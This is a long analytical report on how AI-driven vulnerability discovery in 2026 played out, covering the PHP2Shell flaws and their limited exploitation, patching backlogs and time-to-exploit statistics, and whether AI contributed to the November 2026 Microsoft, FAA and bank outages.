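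On 21 October, CISA said it had not seen anyone exploit the flaws, and the PHP Foundation's director had seen no working exploits. On 22 October, officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan said they knew of no successful attack. But by then a researcher at the startup Tolmo had told CNBC that his team had built an exploit in less than a day.

According to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, the first report of a real victim came on 23 October, when Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, linked an attack on a European government agency to the PHP flaws. Unit 42 withdrew the statement two days later because it could not confirm how the attackers had got in. On the afternoon of 26 October there was still no publicly known victim.

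By then, Adel Karimi, a researcher at the AI company Perplexity, had recorded 35 cases in which an attacker gained control of an unpatched honeypot, or decoy system. Karimi had set up the decoys to be easy targets, so these cases proved that the attack could work, but not that it would work reliably on other systems. CISA added both flaws to its list of exploited vulnerabilities the same day.

Two days later, the security company Dream described a campaign in which a suspected Chinese group had taken over firewalls, the devices that control traffic entering and leaving a network. Arghire (2026) reported in *China-Linked Hackers Exploit PHP2Shell to Root Firewalls* that two of the firewalls belonged to an organisation affiliated with the US government.

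The various counts measure different things, but side by side they show how little most of the attempts achieved:

| Counted by | Up to | Attempts | Confirmed successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, across its network | 22 October | millions | not given |
| Delft Threat Intelligence Lab, on decoys and idle addresses | 26 October | more than 50,000 | not given |
| Adel Karimi, on easy decoys | 26 October | not given | 35 |
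| GreyNoise, on its own sensors | 28 October | 209,276 | 2 |
| Dream, on real machines | 28 October | not given | 25 |

Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, reported thousands of exploit attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the next 45 minutes, hundreds of thousands within two hours and then millions. The counts mostly reflect how easy it is to send a request to every server on the internet, since one person with a script can make a million attempts with an exploit that doesn't work.

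GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) reports two successes, about one for every 100,000 attempts. Both came from the same address, out of 414 that had tried, and each took nine requests and less than 20 seconds. The success rate was low because nearly all the attackers had bad exploits, but the one with a good exploit had little trouble with a vulnerable sensor. Greig's *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (2026) reports that GreyNoise had counted at least six successes by 29 October.

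The dates also affect *time to exploit*, the interval between the release of a patch or disclosure of a flaw and the flaw's first known use in an attack. For PHP2Shell, this was minus four days according to Amazon's record. If only confirmed successes counted, it would be up to five days after the patch, based on public evidence from honeypots. Comparing PHP2Shell with other flaws therefore requires knowing whether each figure counts only confirmed successes.

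### The firewall break-ins

The firewall campaign was very different from the mass attack people had feared. According to Greig, the attackers used PHP2Shell to run commands on the firewalls, then used a second vulnerability, in Linux, to gain full control. Dream recovered an exploit written for that make of firewall, with settings for different versions, along with logs of its use.

*PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported that AI helped with the exploit and that the attackers then targeted Active Directory, the Microsoft system that manages accounts and permissions on many company networks. Control of it can give an intruder access to almost everything else on the network. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) counted 24 compromised firewalls and targets in four countries. The firewalls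 seem to have been Palo Alto Networks models running an outdated operating system (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers*).

Logs from an attacker's own tools are much better evidence than suspicious traffic. However, the account comes from one company, and Greig treated the government breach as an allegation. CISA added the Linux flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 28 October, which fits Dream's account.

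The best-documented real attack exploited PHP hidden inside another product rather than in a website. Log4j had similarly been a hidden part of business systems in 2021. A company could therefore have patched every website it owned and still had a vulnerable copy of PHP at the edge of its network.

### Emergency or overreaction?

On 3 December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether PHP2Shell had been a real emergency or "mass hysteria". OpenAI had called it "one of the most impactful security issues in recent memory". Jake Knott of the security firm watchTowr said on 26 October that the whole industry had spent almost a week using AI on the flaws, and "we're still here, for now". He said firmly that reliable, indiscriminate attacks were not under way.

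The dispute is over whether organisations should have gone offline as well as patching. The flaws were clearly serious, and even people who thought the alarm was exaggerated told everyone to patch. Denis Calderone of Suzu Labs, for example, said that this had not been the moment when "the internet is burning", but agreed with the official advice to patch immediately.

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of what the shutdowns cost. The $5.4 billion figure for CrowdStrike's outage is no guide, because that outage crashed computers inside companies, while the shutdowns closed websites, often briefly. Businesses would have lost some sales and only delayed others, staff would have worked through the night, and members of the public would have been unable to reach a bank or a government office.

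Whether a site should close temporarily depends on how much money it would lose by closing, how much a break-in would cost, and how much closing would reduce the chance of one. Suppose an online shop earns $10,000 an hour and would recover half of any missed sales later. Closing for 12 hours would cost it $60,000. If a break-in would cost $3 million, closing is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of a break-in by more than two percentage points. For a small site with nothing worth stealing, closing would almost certainly cost more than it saved. A bank that holds millions of customers' details might reasonably close for a much smaller reduction in risk.

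With hindsight, two percentage points looks far too high for an ordinary site, given that researchers have confirmed about 25 real break-ins among millions of servers. The officials who gave the advice didn't have that count, but they knew that reliable exploits existed, the details had leaked and there was no patch. Thomas Caspers, vice-president of the German cyber agency BSI, said the planners had expected attackers to move much faster.

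On the evidence, closing sensitive services until the patch arrived was a sensible precaution. Closing sites that held no private data, or that a provider had already protected, is harder to defend. The shutdowns also can't become routine. A bank can close its website for a day once without much harm, but if AI finds a flaw like this every month, repeated closures could do more harm than the occasional break-in.

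That possibility is not remote, since The Hacker News has since carried a warning from PHP about another unpatched flaw that lets attackers run commands. The PHP Foundation (2026) had announced a grant-funded security team in May, but Whittaker noted that PHP's maintainers are receiving more bug reports while the number of contributors stays about the same. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* that OpenAI responded to the PHP case with a five-stage plan for disclosing such flaws, under which maintainers decide who learns of them first.

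### Why the damage was limited

Whittaker gives much of the credit to the disclosure process. The biggest hosts got fixes early, so many sites were already safe by the time most attackers knew about the flaws.

Early patching must have helped, but it can't explain why attacks failed on unpatched machines. GreyNoise had vulnerable sensors online and recorded no successful attacks on them until 28 October, a week after the announcement. Plenty of real servers were vulnerable too, since many run outdated versions of PHP and the official releases covered only versions 8.2 to 8.5. OffSeq lists source-code fixes for three older versions, which an administrator has to build and install separately.

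Another flaw from 2026, a WordPress vulnerability called wp2shell, was easier to exploit. Searchlight Cyber, which discovered it, says attackers were exploiting it less than two days after the patch. The company was promoting its own early-warning service, but the comparison still suggests that a prompt patch is not enough by itself.

The main reason the first week was quiet is therefore probably that the attack was difficult. Caspers said on 22 October that the flaws seemed "a little bit more complicated than expected to exploit". An exploit had to match the version of PHP and the way the server ran it, so the firewall attackers needed separate settings for each version.

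This protection is temporary, though. By 26 October the security firm Trail of Bits had an unreleased exploit. Its chief executive, Dan Guido, said it worked against ordinary server configurations with their usual defences switched on. The difficulty of exploiting the flaws held back unskilled attackers, and most people with working exploits were defenders who kept them private. The same flaws could have done far more damage if the most capable people had been criminals.

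Undetected intrusion is the hardest explanation to rule out. It can't explain the absence of mass disruption, because people would notice if thousands of websites failed or displayed ransom demands. But spies try to stay hidden, and the firewall campaign came to light only because Dream obtained the attackers' tools. Attackers who had the details on 17 October would have had four days to use them before the patches became public, although the biggest hosts were due to get the fixes earlier.

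Break-ins on unpatched servers could separate these explanations. If fast patching prevented most of the damage, break-ins should have been common on servers that stayed unpatched into November. If they were rare there too, the difficulty of exploiting the flaws mattered more. A sudden jump in break-ins on unpatched servers after someone published a reliable exploit would show that a lack of working exploits had been holding attackers back.

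To look for hidden intrusions, investigators could examine a random sample of servers and firewalls that had been vulnerable in late October, including their logs from 17 October onwards. If they checked 1,000 machines thoroughly and found nothing, they could be 95% confident that attackers had broken into fewer than about 0.3% of all such machines. But if ten million had been vulnerable, there could still have been almost 30,000 break-ins, so this result would not rule out a large spying campaign.

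## Can defenders repair flaws as fast as AI finds them?

Defenders can't currently repair flaws as fast as AI finds them. The number of newly published vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026, and organisations were already taking longer to patch before that. The gap is less dangerous than it sounds, because attackers use only a small share of known flaws. Defenders can be slow with most repairs if they quickly fix the few flaws that attackers will use. But they have to guess which those are, and some important systems cannot be patched at all.

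### From a report to an installed patch

The first delay comes when the people who maintain the software have to check that a reported flaw is real. A team that can handle ten reports a week but receives twelve will be 104 reports behind after a year. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* describes how backlogs forced the closure of programmes that reward people for reporting bugs, including one run by cURL, a widely used data-transfer tool.

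The next step is to write and test a fix. Mozilla has paid staff to do this, but many of the open-source maintainers who received Anthropic's Glasswing reports did not, and most of the serious flaws reported to them were still unpatched in May.

Customers may not be able to install a patch as soon as it is published. If the faulty code is a component of other products, each supplier has to add the new version to its own product, test it and release another update. Meanwhile, attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that attackers are getting better at using AI for this, so once a patch is released, delay becomes more dangerous for everyone who has yet to install it.

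The last delays occur inside the organisation that uses the software. Its staff must find every affected machine, test the patch, get approval and wait for a time when they can safely restart the system. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* reports findings from Verizon's annual study of data breaches, which covers more than 13,000 organisations. The median time to patch a flaw fully rose from 32 days to 43. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38% the year before.

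AI bug-hunting did not cause that decline. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that the data runs from November 2024 to October 2025, before the surge in flaws found by AI. The median organisation was already struggling, with 16 of the catalogue's flaws to patch, up from 11.

*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports on more than a billion patching records that the security company Qualys supplied to Verizon. The median time from detecting a flaw on a machine to closing it stayed at nine days. That is much shorter than Verizon's figure of 43 days, probably because Verizon counts a flaw as fixed only when an organisation has patched its last affected machine. But 35% of cases were still open four weeks after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27% a year earlier, and about 9% had no prospect of a fix.

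Over the same year, the number of cases rose from 296 million to 527 million. By these figures, defenders closed about 216 million cases within four weeks in 2024 and about 343 million in 2025, an increase of almost 60%. But the number still open after four weeks rose from 80 million to 184 million. Some of the growth may reflect Qualys monitoring more machines. Qualys also sells patching tools, so it has a commercial interest in Abbasi's conclusion that only automation can close the gap. But Verizon also suggested that there may be a natural limit to how fast organisations can patch by hand. runZero quotes Verizon's estimate that organisations at their best fix 30% to 40% of known exploited cases in the first week.

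### Systems that may never get a patch

Some software has nobody left to patch it. The company that made it may have closed or ended support, or a volunteer may have abandoned the project while other programs still depended on it. An owner with the source code could pay someone else to fix it, but many have only the finished program.

In the essay *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, the security expert Bruce Schneier notes that much of the software in embedded devices, such as cameras, routers and factory controllers, has no dedicated security team and that some of it cannot accept updates. Even when an update exists, someone may have to visit the device to install it. Medical and industrial equipment may also need new safety tests after any change, and a factory that runs all year has few chances to stop a controller for an update.

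Britain's NCSC, quoted by Check Point, says that technology out of support "can't receive updates". The usual advice is to replace such systems or, until then, to cut them off from the internet and filter what reaches them. Isolation works well for an old machine that does one job, but not for a firewall that must be connected to the internet to do its job. CISA issued a separate directive in 2026 on unsupported devices at the edge of federal networks.

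AI makes unsupported systems riskier even if it finds no more flaws in them than in newer ones. A flaw in a browser is dangerous until the update reaches users, which may take days. A flaw in a camera that its maker no longer updates stays useful to attackers for as long as the camera is plugged in, so the number of flaws they can use keeps growing.

### What the counts measure

A *CVE* is an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new ones for 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck said that AI-assisted searching was behind "a majority of what we're seeing". Anthropic accounted for only 442, or about 0.5%, so most of the increase came from other people using AI tools.

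The CVE count gives the same weight to a trivial flaw as to a disastrous one. It leaves out flaws that nobody has reported, and Ullrich (2026), in *WordPress Exploitation Underway (CVE-2026-63030)*, notes that many flaws in WordPress plugins never receive a CVE number. The count also exaggerates the work of patching, because one update can repair dozens of flaws, so twice as many CVEs don't require twice as many patches. Rapid7 (2026) counted 137 vulnerabilities in Microsoft's main May release, plus 133 in browsers, but a company can usually install such fixes in a handful of updates.

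Counts of exploited flaws are much smaller, and they differ sixfold for the same half-year:

| Counted by | Period in 2026 | Exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | January to June | 495 |
| Flashpoint | January to June | 239 |
| CISA | January to June | 82 |
| Google | January to August | 141 |

VulnCheck's total comes from *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), and the Flashpoint and CISA totals come from Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report*. Flaws in WordPress plugins and similar website software made up a third of VulnCheck's list. CISA's list is short partly because it omits some flaws that attackers are using. VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 of the flaws against its decoy machines, and CISA had listed only 12 of those. An organisation that patches only what CISA lists will leave some actively exploited flaws open.

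The two totals also imply different growth rates for exploitation. VulnCheck's rose by 10% from the previous half-year, while the number of CVEs rose by 45%. Google's count was 127 for the whole of 2025, so its monthly average rose by about two thirds in 2026. Google counted only flaws that were both disclosed and exploited within the period, while VulnCheck's list includes old flaws that attackers have only recently begun to exploit. Google also had data for July and August, when monthly disclosures passed 10,000, about twice January's figure. The slower growth that VulnCheck found may therefore have ended over the summer.

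Garrity divided the 495 exploited flaws by the number of CVEs published in the same six months and got 1.4%, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. This ratio only approximates the chance that attackers will exploit a new flaw, because many of the 495 were old and some new flaws will first be exploited years from now. Attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI, or 1.3%. So far, attackers seem about as likely to exploit a flaw found with AI as any other.

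### Has time to exploit fallen to minus seven days?

Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, estimates in *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) that the mean time to exploit was minus seven days in 2025. Speakers and vendors often repeat this as the current figure. The mean was 63 days in 2018 and minus one day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Duo gives 44 days for 2020 and early 2021, and 32 days for 2021 and 2022.

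The figure is a mean that covers only exploited flaws, so it does not show that attackers usually exploit a flaw a week before its patch comes out. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reports that Mandiant's 2023 figure of five days came from 138 exploited flaws. Attackers had used 97 of them before a patch existed. Even among flaws with publicly available exploit code, 72% had no known attacks.

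Suppose that attackers exploit 100 flaws. They first use 70 of them an average of 19 days before the patch and the other 30 an average of 21 days after it. The mean time from patch to first exploitation is minus seven days, but defenders had an average of three weeks to patch 30 of the flaws. If attackers exploit about 1.4% of published flaws, there would be roughly 7,000 others that they did not exploit.

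The mean can also fall without attackers getting faster. If 80 of the 100 flaws were zero-days instead of 70, and the two averages stayed the same, the mean would drop to minus 11 days. Some of the fall since 2018 could come from attackers choosing more zero-days or investigators getting better at spotting them.

The data are also distorted because they cannot yet include late attacks, such as the first use in 2028 of a flaw published in 2025. Leaving these out can turn an ordinary mean negative. If attackers later used ten more flaws in the example, each two years after its patch, the mean would rise from minus seven days to plus 60. StackHawk (2026) acknowledges the omission but argues that it cannot turn a mean negative, though it was discussing a trimmed mean, which drops extreme values and so moves less. Late attacks are common. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) shows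 that for 148 of the 495 flaws, the first evidence of exploitation came more than a year after publication. However, Mandiant's earlier figures presumably had a similar gap, so the downward trend is probably real.

The dates are rough because investigators often don't disclose when exploitation began, or give only the month or quarter, according to CPO Magazine's *Mandiant*. The mean also leaves out the most neglected products, as Mandiant doesn't count attacks on unsupported technology as zero-days, according to *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024).

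Other organisations get very different answers because they start or stop the clock at different points:

| Source | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mandiant, 2025 | patch release to first known attack | mean of −7 days |
| VulnCheck, first half of 2026 | CVE publication to first evidence of an attack | median of 80 days |
| Rapid7, 2025 | publication to CISA listing | median of 5 days, mean of 28.5 |
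| Zero Day Clock, 2024 | disclosure to first observed exploit | median of 4 hours |

A few slow cases can pull the mean far above the median, as they do in Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026). Resilient Cyber reports a figure of four hours from the Zero Day Clock. That figure may be so short partly because one of the clock's sources is a database of exploit code, and people can publish code for a flaw long before anyone uses it in an attack.

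Flaws that attackers first exploited after a patch was released are the most useful guide for setting a patching deadline. StackHawk cites Google's finding that attackers had exploited 12% of these flaws within a day of the patch, 29% within a week and 56% within a month. An organisation that takes 43 days to finish patching would be too late for more than half of them. Patching quickly also helps against zero-days, because more attackers start exploiting them after the first ones do. At least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software before the patch in July 2025, and three more did so afterwards.

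None of this shows that AI pushed the mean below zero. Kutscher wrote that 2025 was not a year in which breaches were "the direct result of AI". AI's effect is more likely to show up in the figures for 2026. Google attributed that year's rise in exploitation mainly to attackers quickly turning known flaws into exploits, rather than to a surge in new zero-days.

### The "patch wave" and the danger of rushing

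On 1 May 2026, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates across all kinds of software, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*. Whitehouse blamed decades of "technical debt", meaning old or hastily written code that developers never went back to fix, and expected AI to cause a "forced correction". He was right about the volume, as disclosures doubled between January and August.

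Computer Weekly's *UK's NCSC warns of ‘wave of patches’* reports that the NCSC advises organisations to patch internet-facing systems first and then work inwards. The agency also recommends turning on automatic updates where possible, ideally ones that need no restart. Where automatic updates aren't possible, it advises organisations to plan for more frequent updates and accept some disruption.

The disruption from patching depends on how often patches fail. Suppose an organisation installs 80 patches a month and 0.5% of them cause an outage. It can expect 0.4 outages a month, or about five a year. Now suppose the wave of patches doubles that number to 160 and leaves less time for testing, so that 1% cause an outage. It can then expect 1.6 outages a month, or about 19 a year, which is four times as many. The chance of a month without an outage falls from about 67% to 20%.

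Testing all 160 patches properly would keep the expected number of outages at 0.8 a month, but flaws would stay open for longer. If an average outage costs $20,000, the extra 0.8 outages from rushing cost $16,000 a month. If a break-in costs $2 million, rushing saves money only if it lowers the monthly chance of one by more than 0.8 percentage points. Rushing patches for login pages and firewalls might do that, but rushing a patch for a minor flaw in an internal printing system is unlikely to.

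A better plan is to rush only the patches that matter most. If the organisation rushes 16 of the 160 and tests the other 144 as before, it can expect 0.88 outages, barely more than if it had tested everything. Choosing the right 16 is difficult. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) argues that security teams need to know not only a flaw's severity score but also whether attackers are using it, which systems are exposed and what a breach would do to the business.

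US policy moved the same way in June, when CISA (2026) ordered federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and put off lower-risk ones. The order ranks flaws by whether the system is publicly exposed, whether attackers have used the flaw, whether they can automate the attack and how much control the attack gives them. Garrity notes that the shortest deadline is three days. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for the US government, told suppliers to adopt matching rules by 7 December.

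The failure rates in this example are invented because reliable real ones are scarce. Verizon and Qualys measure how quickly organisations patch, not how often a patch breaks something. A single rate would also be misleading, since a browser update and a change to a bank's payment system carry very different risks. An organisation could keep its own records, but if it installed 80 patches a month, it would see only about five outages a year at a failure rate of 0.5% and ten at 1%. It would need at least a year of data to tell those rates apart with any confidence. Some people blamed a rise in outages on hurried patching in November 2026, but without such records nobody can say how much of that rise was to be expected.

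The risk of systemic failure depends on whether the outages happen together. If each organisation's patches fail because of a quirk in its own systems, 1.6 outages a month is an expensive nuisance. If the patch itself is faulty, everyone who installs it that day has an outage at once, as CrowdStrike's customers did in 2024. Shorter deadlines make this worse, because more organisations install the same patch before anyone discovers the fault. Suppliers can limit the damage by releasing an update to 1% of customers first and waiting a few hours. That delay is short compared with a three-day deadline, but it is riskier when attacks have already begun.

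### Does AI favour defenders in the long run?

Schneier makes the optimistic case that a defender who finds and patches a flaw takes it away from every attacker for good, while an attacker who finds one can use it only until someone repairs it. Developers can also run AI on new code before releasing it, so that easily found flaws never reach customers. In time, AI agents might continuously scan and repair the software on a network without waiting for the vendor, although licences would have to change to allow this.

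Garrity also thinks defenders gain more for now, mostly because they are likely to find flaws before attackers do. Garrity judged the dangers of AI finding flaws "overhyped" and its impact "real but modest", based on data to the end of June. That judgment was fair at the time, but it came before the summer's jump in disclosures and the PHP flaws in October.

The optimistic case depends on whether AI can speed up every step from reporting a flaw to installing the fix. So far, finding flaws faster has mostly moved the backlog to later steps. Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) summarises an article by Melissa Hathaway that calls for sustained investment in automated repair before adversaries exploit the backlog. Attackers can also reuse one flaw against thousands of targets, while defenders need every supplier and owner to act.

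Reliable AI-written patches would help defenders a great deal, but there is little hard evidence on how reliable they are. In April 2026, Schneier wrote that AI was "not very good" at writing patches. He doubted that it would fix flaws as easily as it found them, because repairs require a broader understanding of the program. This was an expert's judgement, not a measurement, and models have improved a good deal since.

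A patch is harder to check than an exploit. An exploit either gains access or it doesn't, so a model can test its own work and try again. A patch has to stop the attack, stop close variants of it and leave everything else working. A model could stop the original attack by blocking one particular input while leaving the underlying mistake in place. People make this error too, and Log4j needed three patches. In a convincing trial, independent attackers would try to get past AI-written patches for several hundred real flaws, and the patched programs would then run on ordinary work for some weeks. The patches would have to do at least as well as those written by maintainers.

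Patches don't help a device that cannot install them. Browsers, phones and cloud services, whose makers can update almost every copy within days, will probably become harder to attack over the next few years. Old firewalls, hospital equipment and factory controllers will probably become easier to attack, because they will stay the same as attackers' tools improve. Their owners will have to pay for replacements to get much of the defensive benefit of AI.

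## Did AI cause the outages of November 2026?

There is no good evidence that AI caused any of these outages. Between 12 and 17 November 2026, Microsoft's email service failed worldwide, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped all flight departures in the United States, and at least five other large organisations had technical trouble. The Microsoft and FAA failures have detailed explanations, and neither involves AI. The other organisations explained their smaller failures in only a sentence or two, which leaves more room for doubt.

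The outages came less than a month after the PHP flaws, and people began to suspect an attack. ABC News' *What to know about recent tech outages spurring cyberattack fears* (2026) lists most of the failures and the official statements about them. Three senior officials, including the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, said there was no evidence of a cyberattack. If there was no attack, attackers' use of AI did not directly cause the outages, but AI could still have contributed through hurried repairs.

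| Date | What failed | How long | Stated cause | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12–13 November | Microsoft's email and related services | almost 24 hours | defect in a July fix, according to Microsoft | probably a coincidence |
| 13 November | FAA radio and radar links, which halted US departures | more than 4 hours | bad router installation, according to the head of the FAA | coincidence |
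| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase's online services, with delays at other banks | not given | "software bug", according to Chase | unclear |
| 16 November | United Airlines' apps for pilots | resolved "quickly" | "technology issue", according to United | unclear |
| 17 November | Apple Pay, the App Store and iCloud | many systems back the same day | an internal update, according to Apple | unclear |
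| 17 November | Marriott's website and app logins | resolved the same day | technical issue, according to Marriott | unclear |
| 17 November | a classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) | "temporary" | routine maintenance, according to the NSA | unclear |

### Microsoft's email failure

Connections to Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations, pass through a group of servers called a network gateway. In July, Microsoft installed a Windows fix made specifically for these servers. The fix ran without trouble for more than three months, according to Microsoft's preliminary report of 15 November, reproduced in Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026).

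The fix contained a defect that caused *lock contention*. A lock lets only one part of a program use a piece of shared data at a time, and contention occurs when other parts have to wait for it. A server with more processor cores runs more parts of the program at once, so more of them can be waiting. Under heavy load, the contention used up the server's processing power and memory until it stopped responding. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, reported that Microsoft had tested the fix under load, but mainly on weaker machines with fewer cores. CrowdStrike made a similar mistake in 2024, when it ran its tests with the one setting under which the fault did no harm.

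Three things then increased the load on each server. About 15 hours before the outage, traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, switched automatically to the gateway that Exchange Online used. Nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was already out of service. Finally, traffic rose to its usual peak during the American working day.

An example shows why the combination mattered, though all its numbers are invented except the 14% loss of servers. Suppose the gateway has 100 servers, each handling 100 units of traffic at the American peak, and the defect makes a server lock up above 125 units. Losing 14 servers raises the load on each of the other 86 to about 116 units. With all 100 servers running, 10% more traffic from Teams raises the load to 110. Neither change alone causes a failure, but together they raise the load to about 128. Once one more server locks up, the remaining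 85 must each handle about 129 units, and by the time only 20 are left, each must handle 550.

The automatic rerouting that normally protects the service therefore spread the failure. Microsoft divides its network into partitions to keep failures within one region, but they did not contain this one. More than 80% of the gateway servers eventually stopped responding. This was both a common-mode failure, because the servers all had the same defect, and a cascading one, because each server that failed overloaded the rest.

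Data from outside Microsoft supports this account. Infoblox's *Anatomy of a Cascading Failure* (2026) uses traffic records from many broadband providers to track the collapse minute by minute. Exchange traffic in Santiago and Chicago fell first, at about 17:33 UTC. Most of the United States and Canada followed within eight minutes, and London, Brazil and India were down by 17:52. An hour after the collapse began, total Exchange traffic had fallen by 84%. These records cannot show a defect inside a server, but we would expect a failure to spread between continents this quickly if traffic was being rerouted onto servers with the same fault.

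Restarting the servers did not work at first, because phones and computers kept trying to reconnect and immediately overwhelmed each server that came back. Connection attempts rose to as much as 68% above their expected level, while responses fell to about 73% below theirs. Engineers call this a *metastable failure*, in which a backlog keeps a system down after the original trigger has gone.

Microsoft's usual methods for undoing a change didn't help either, because the faulty code was months old. Engineers had to write an update that restored the earlier version of the code, then apply it to large parts of a region at a time. Teams and several other services could move to a different gateway, but Exchange Online was too large to move.

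Published figures for the length of the outage differ because they use different start and end points. Infoblox counts almost 18 hours, from the collapse in traffic at 17:35 UTC on 12 November to the first broad recovery at about 11:20 the next morning. 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026) cites Microsoft's final report, which counts 23 hours and 50 minutes, from 16:20 on 12 November to 16:10 on 13 November. Microsoft's period includes the time before the collapse, when some servers were presumably already failing, and the slow return of the last services.

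### What Microsoft's final report changed

Microsoft's account changed over the following week. On 13 November, the company blamed a technical issue that followed a network capacity upgrade, according to KIRO 7's *Microsoft attributes massive global email outage to technical issue* (2026). Its preliminary report of 15 November described the July defect and said that an unrelated fault had removed the 14% of capacity. The final version of 20 November, Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), instead attributes the lost capacity to planned maintenance.

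Both explanations of the lost capacity could be true if something went wrong during the maintenance. The difference matters because planned maintenance often includes installing patches, so security work may have helped trigger the outage. But Microsoft also states that the three conditions together were within the normal operating range and would not have caused a disruption without the defect. The main fault would therefore still be the July code, even if patching had taken the servers out of service.

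The final report also corrected the early statement that no email had been lost. According to a summary by the technology site Neowin, quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026), all queued business email eventually arrived, but some messages to consumer mailboxes that had been inactive for more than 30 days expired, and the senders received failure notices. The outage also delayed a feature that removes malicious emails after delivery, so an ordinary software fault temporarily weakened customers' protection against attackers.

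Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365* (2026) reported that Microsoft insisted AI had not caused the outage. Microsoft sells AI, so it has an interest in saying so. AI could have contributed if it wrote the July fix, or if it found the flaw that the fix repaired and engineers rushed the fix out. But the fix went through load tests and then ran for three months, so the mistake looks more like testing on the wrong hardware than skipping tests. The rush of repairs after the PHP flaws in October can't explain a defect that Microsoft introduced in July.

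On present evidence, AI's link to the Microsoft outage was therefore probably a coincidence. Records showing who or what wrote the July fix, and why Microsoft needed it, could change that judgement.

### The national ground stop

At about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 13 November, controllers across the United States began to lose reliable radio and radar links. The trouble affected 17 of the FAA's 22 en route centres, which handle aircraft flying between airports. The agency stopped departures nationwide until 8:15 p.m. The approximately 3,500 aircraft already in the air landed safely, according to *What we know about what caused the FAA's nationwide ground stop* (Scribner, 2026).

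The FAA was replacing old copper lines with fibre-optic cable, and its contractor, L3Harris, was installing new routers, the devices that direct traffic across a network. In testimony to a House subcommittee on 1 December, FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford traced the failure to an unsuccessful installation attempt in El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October. NPR's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026) reports his account of the technician's return on 13 November. The main fibre line had a fault that the technician did not know about, and the new router could not configure itself properly. The technician forced the change through anyway, setting off a flood of signals that spread from a backup copper line through the network.

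According to the FAA's question-and-answer page, published on 15 November, the flood consisted of roughly 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, or 200 to 250 a second. Modern network equipment could handle that easily, but it destabilised the FAA's much older equipment. The network recovered after L3Harris blocked traffic from the El Dorado site and from a radar site in Amarillo, Texas. The FAA then switched off the broadcasting function involved on about 60 similar routers so that they could not start another flood.

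The organisations involved describe the cause differently. In an updated statement, L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by the recent switch from copper to fibre (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*). The router's manufacturer said the device had worked as the installer configured it. Bedford told Congress that the preliminary root cause was a "bad installation" (ABC News, 2026, *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop*).

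These accounts are largely compatible. A faulty line could have stopped the new router from configuring itself, and the technician could then have forced the installation. An incompatibility with older routers could have caused one badly configured device to flood the network. The companies and the agency mainly disagree about which step was the real mistake, which affects who gets the blame and perhaps who pays.

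The government also had a reason to emphasise old equipment. It was seeking $30 billion to modernise air traffic control before the ground stop, and raised the request to $50 billion afterwards. Claims that only new technology would have prevented the failure therefore deserve caution. But the funding request is no reason to suspect AI, and L3Harris would have had a strong interest in blaming an outside attacker if there had been any sign of one.

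It is also uncertain how many flights were cancelled because of the ground stop. Hanson gives the FAA's count of about 12,462 cancellations, along with the agency's caution that the ground stop did not directly cause all of them. Scribner rounds the same figure to "more than 12,000" and omits the caution. Careful estimates could differ by thousands, because an analyst would have to subtract the cancellations that airlines would have made anyway and decide whether to include the following days, when airlines were still moving crews and aircraft back into position.

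AI did not cause this failure. The move from copper to fibre was a planned modernisation, which L3Harris said was more than 70% complete, and was not a response to flaws found by AI. The failure began with a difficult installation on a legacy system and would have happened in much the same way without AI models.

### The smaller failures

Chase, the largest US bank, had an outage on Monday 16 November that delayed online transactions at several other banks. Of the five smaller outages, it may have affected the most people. Chase called the cause a "software bug", which could mean a typing error by an engineer, a faulty patch or bad code written by AI. That description is too vague to show whether AI contributed to the outage or it was a coincidence.

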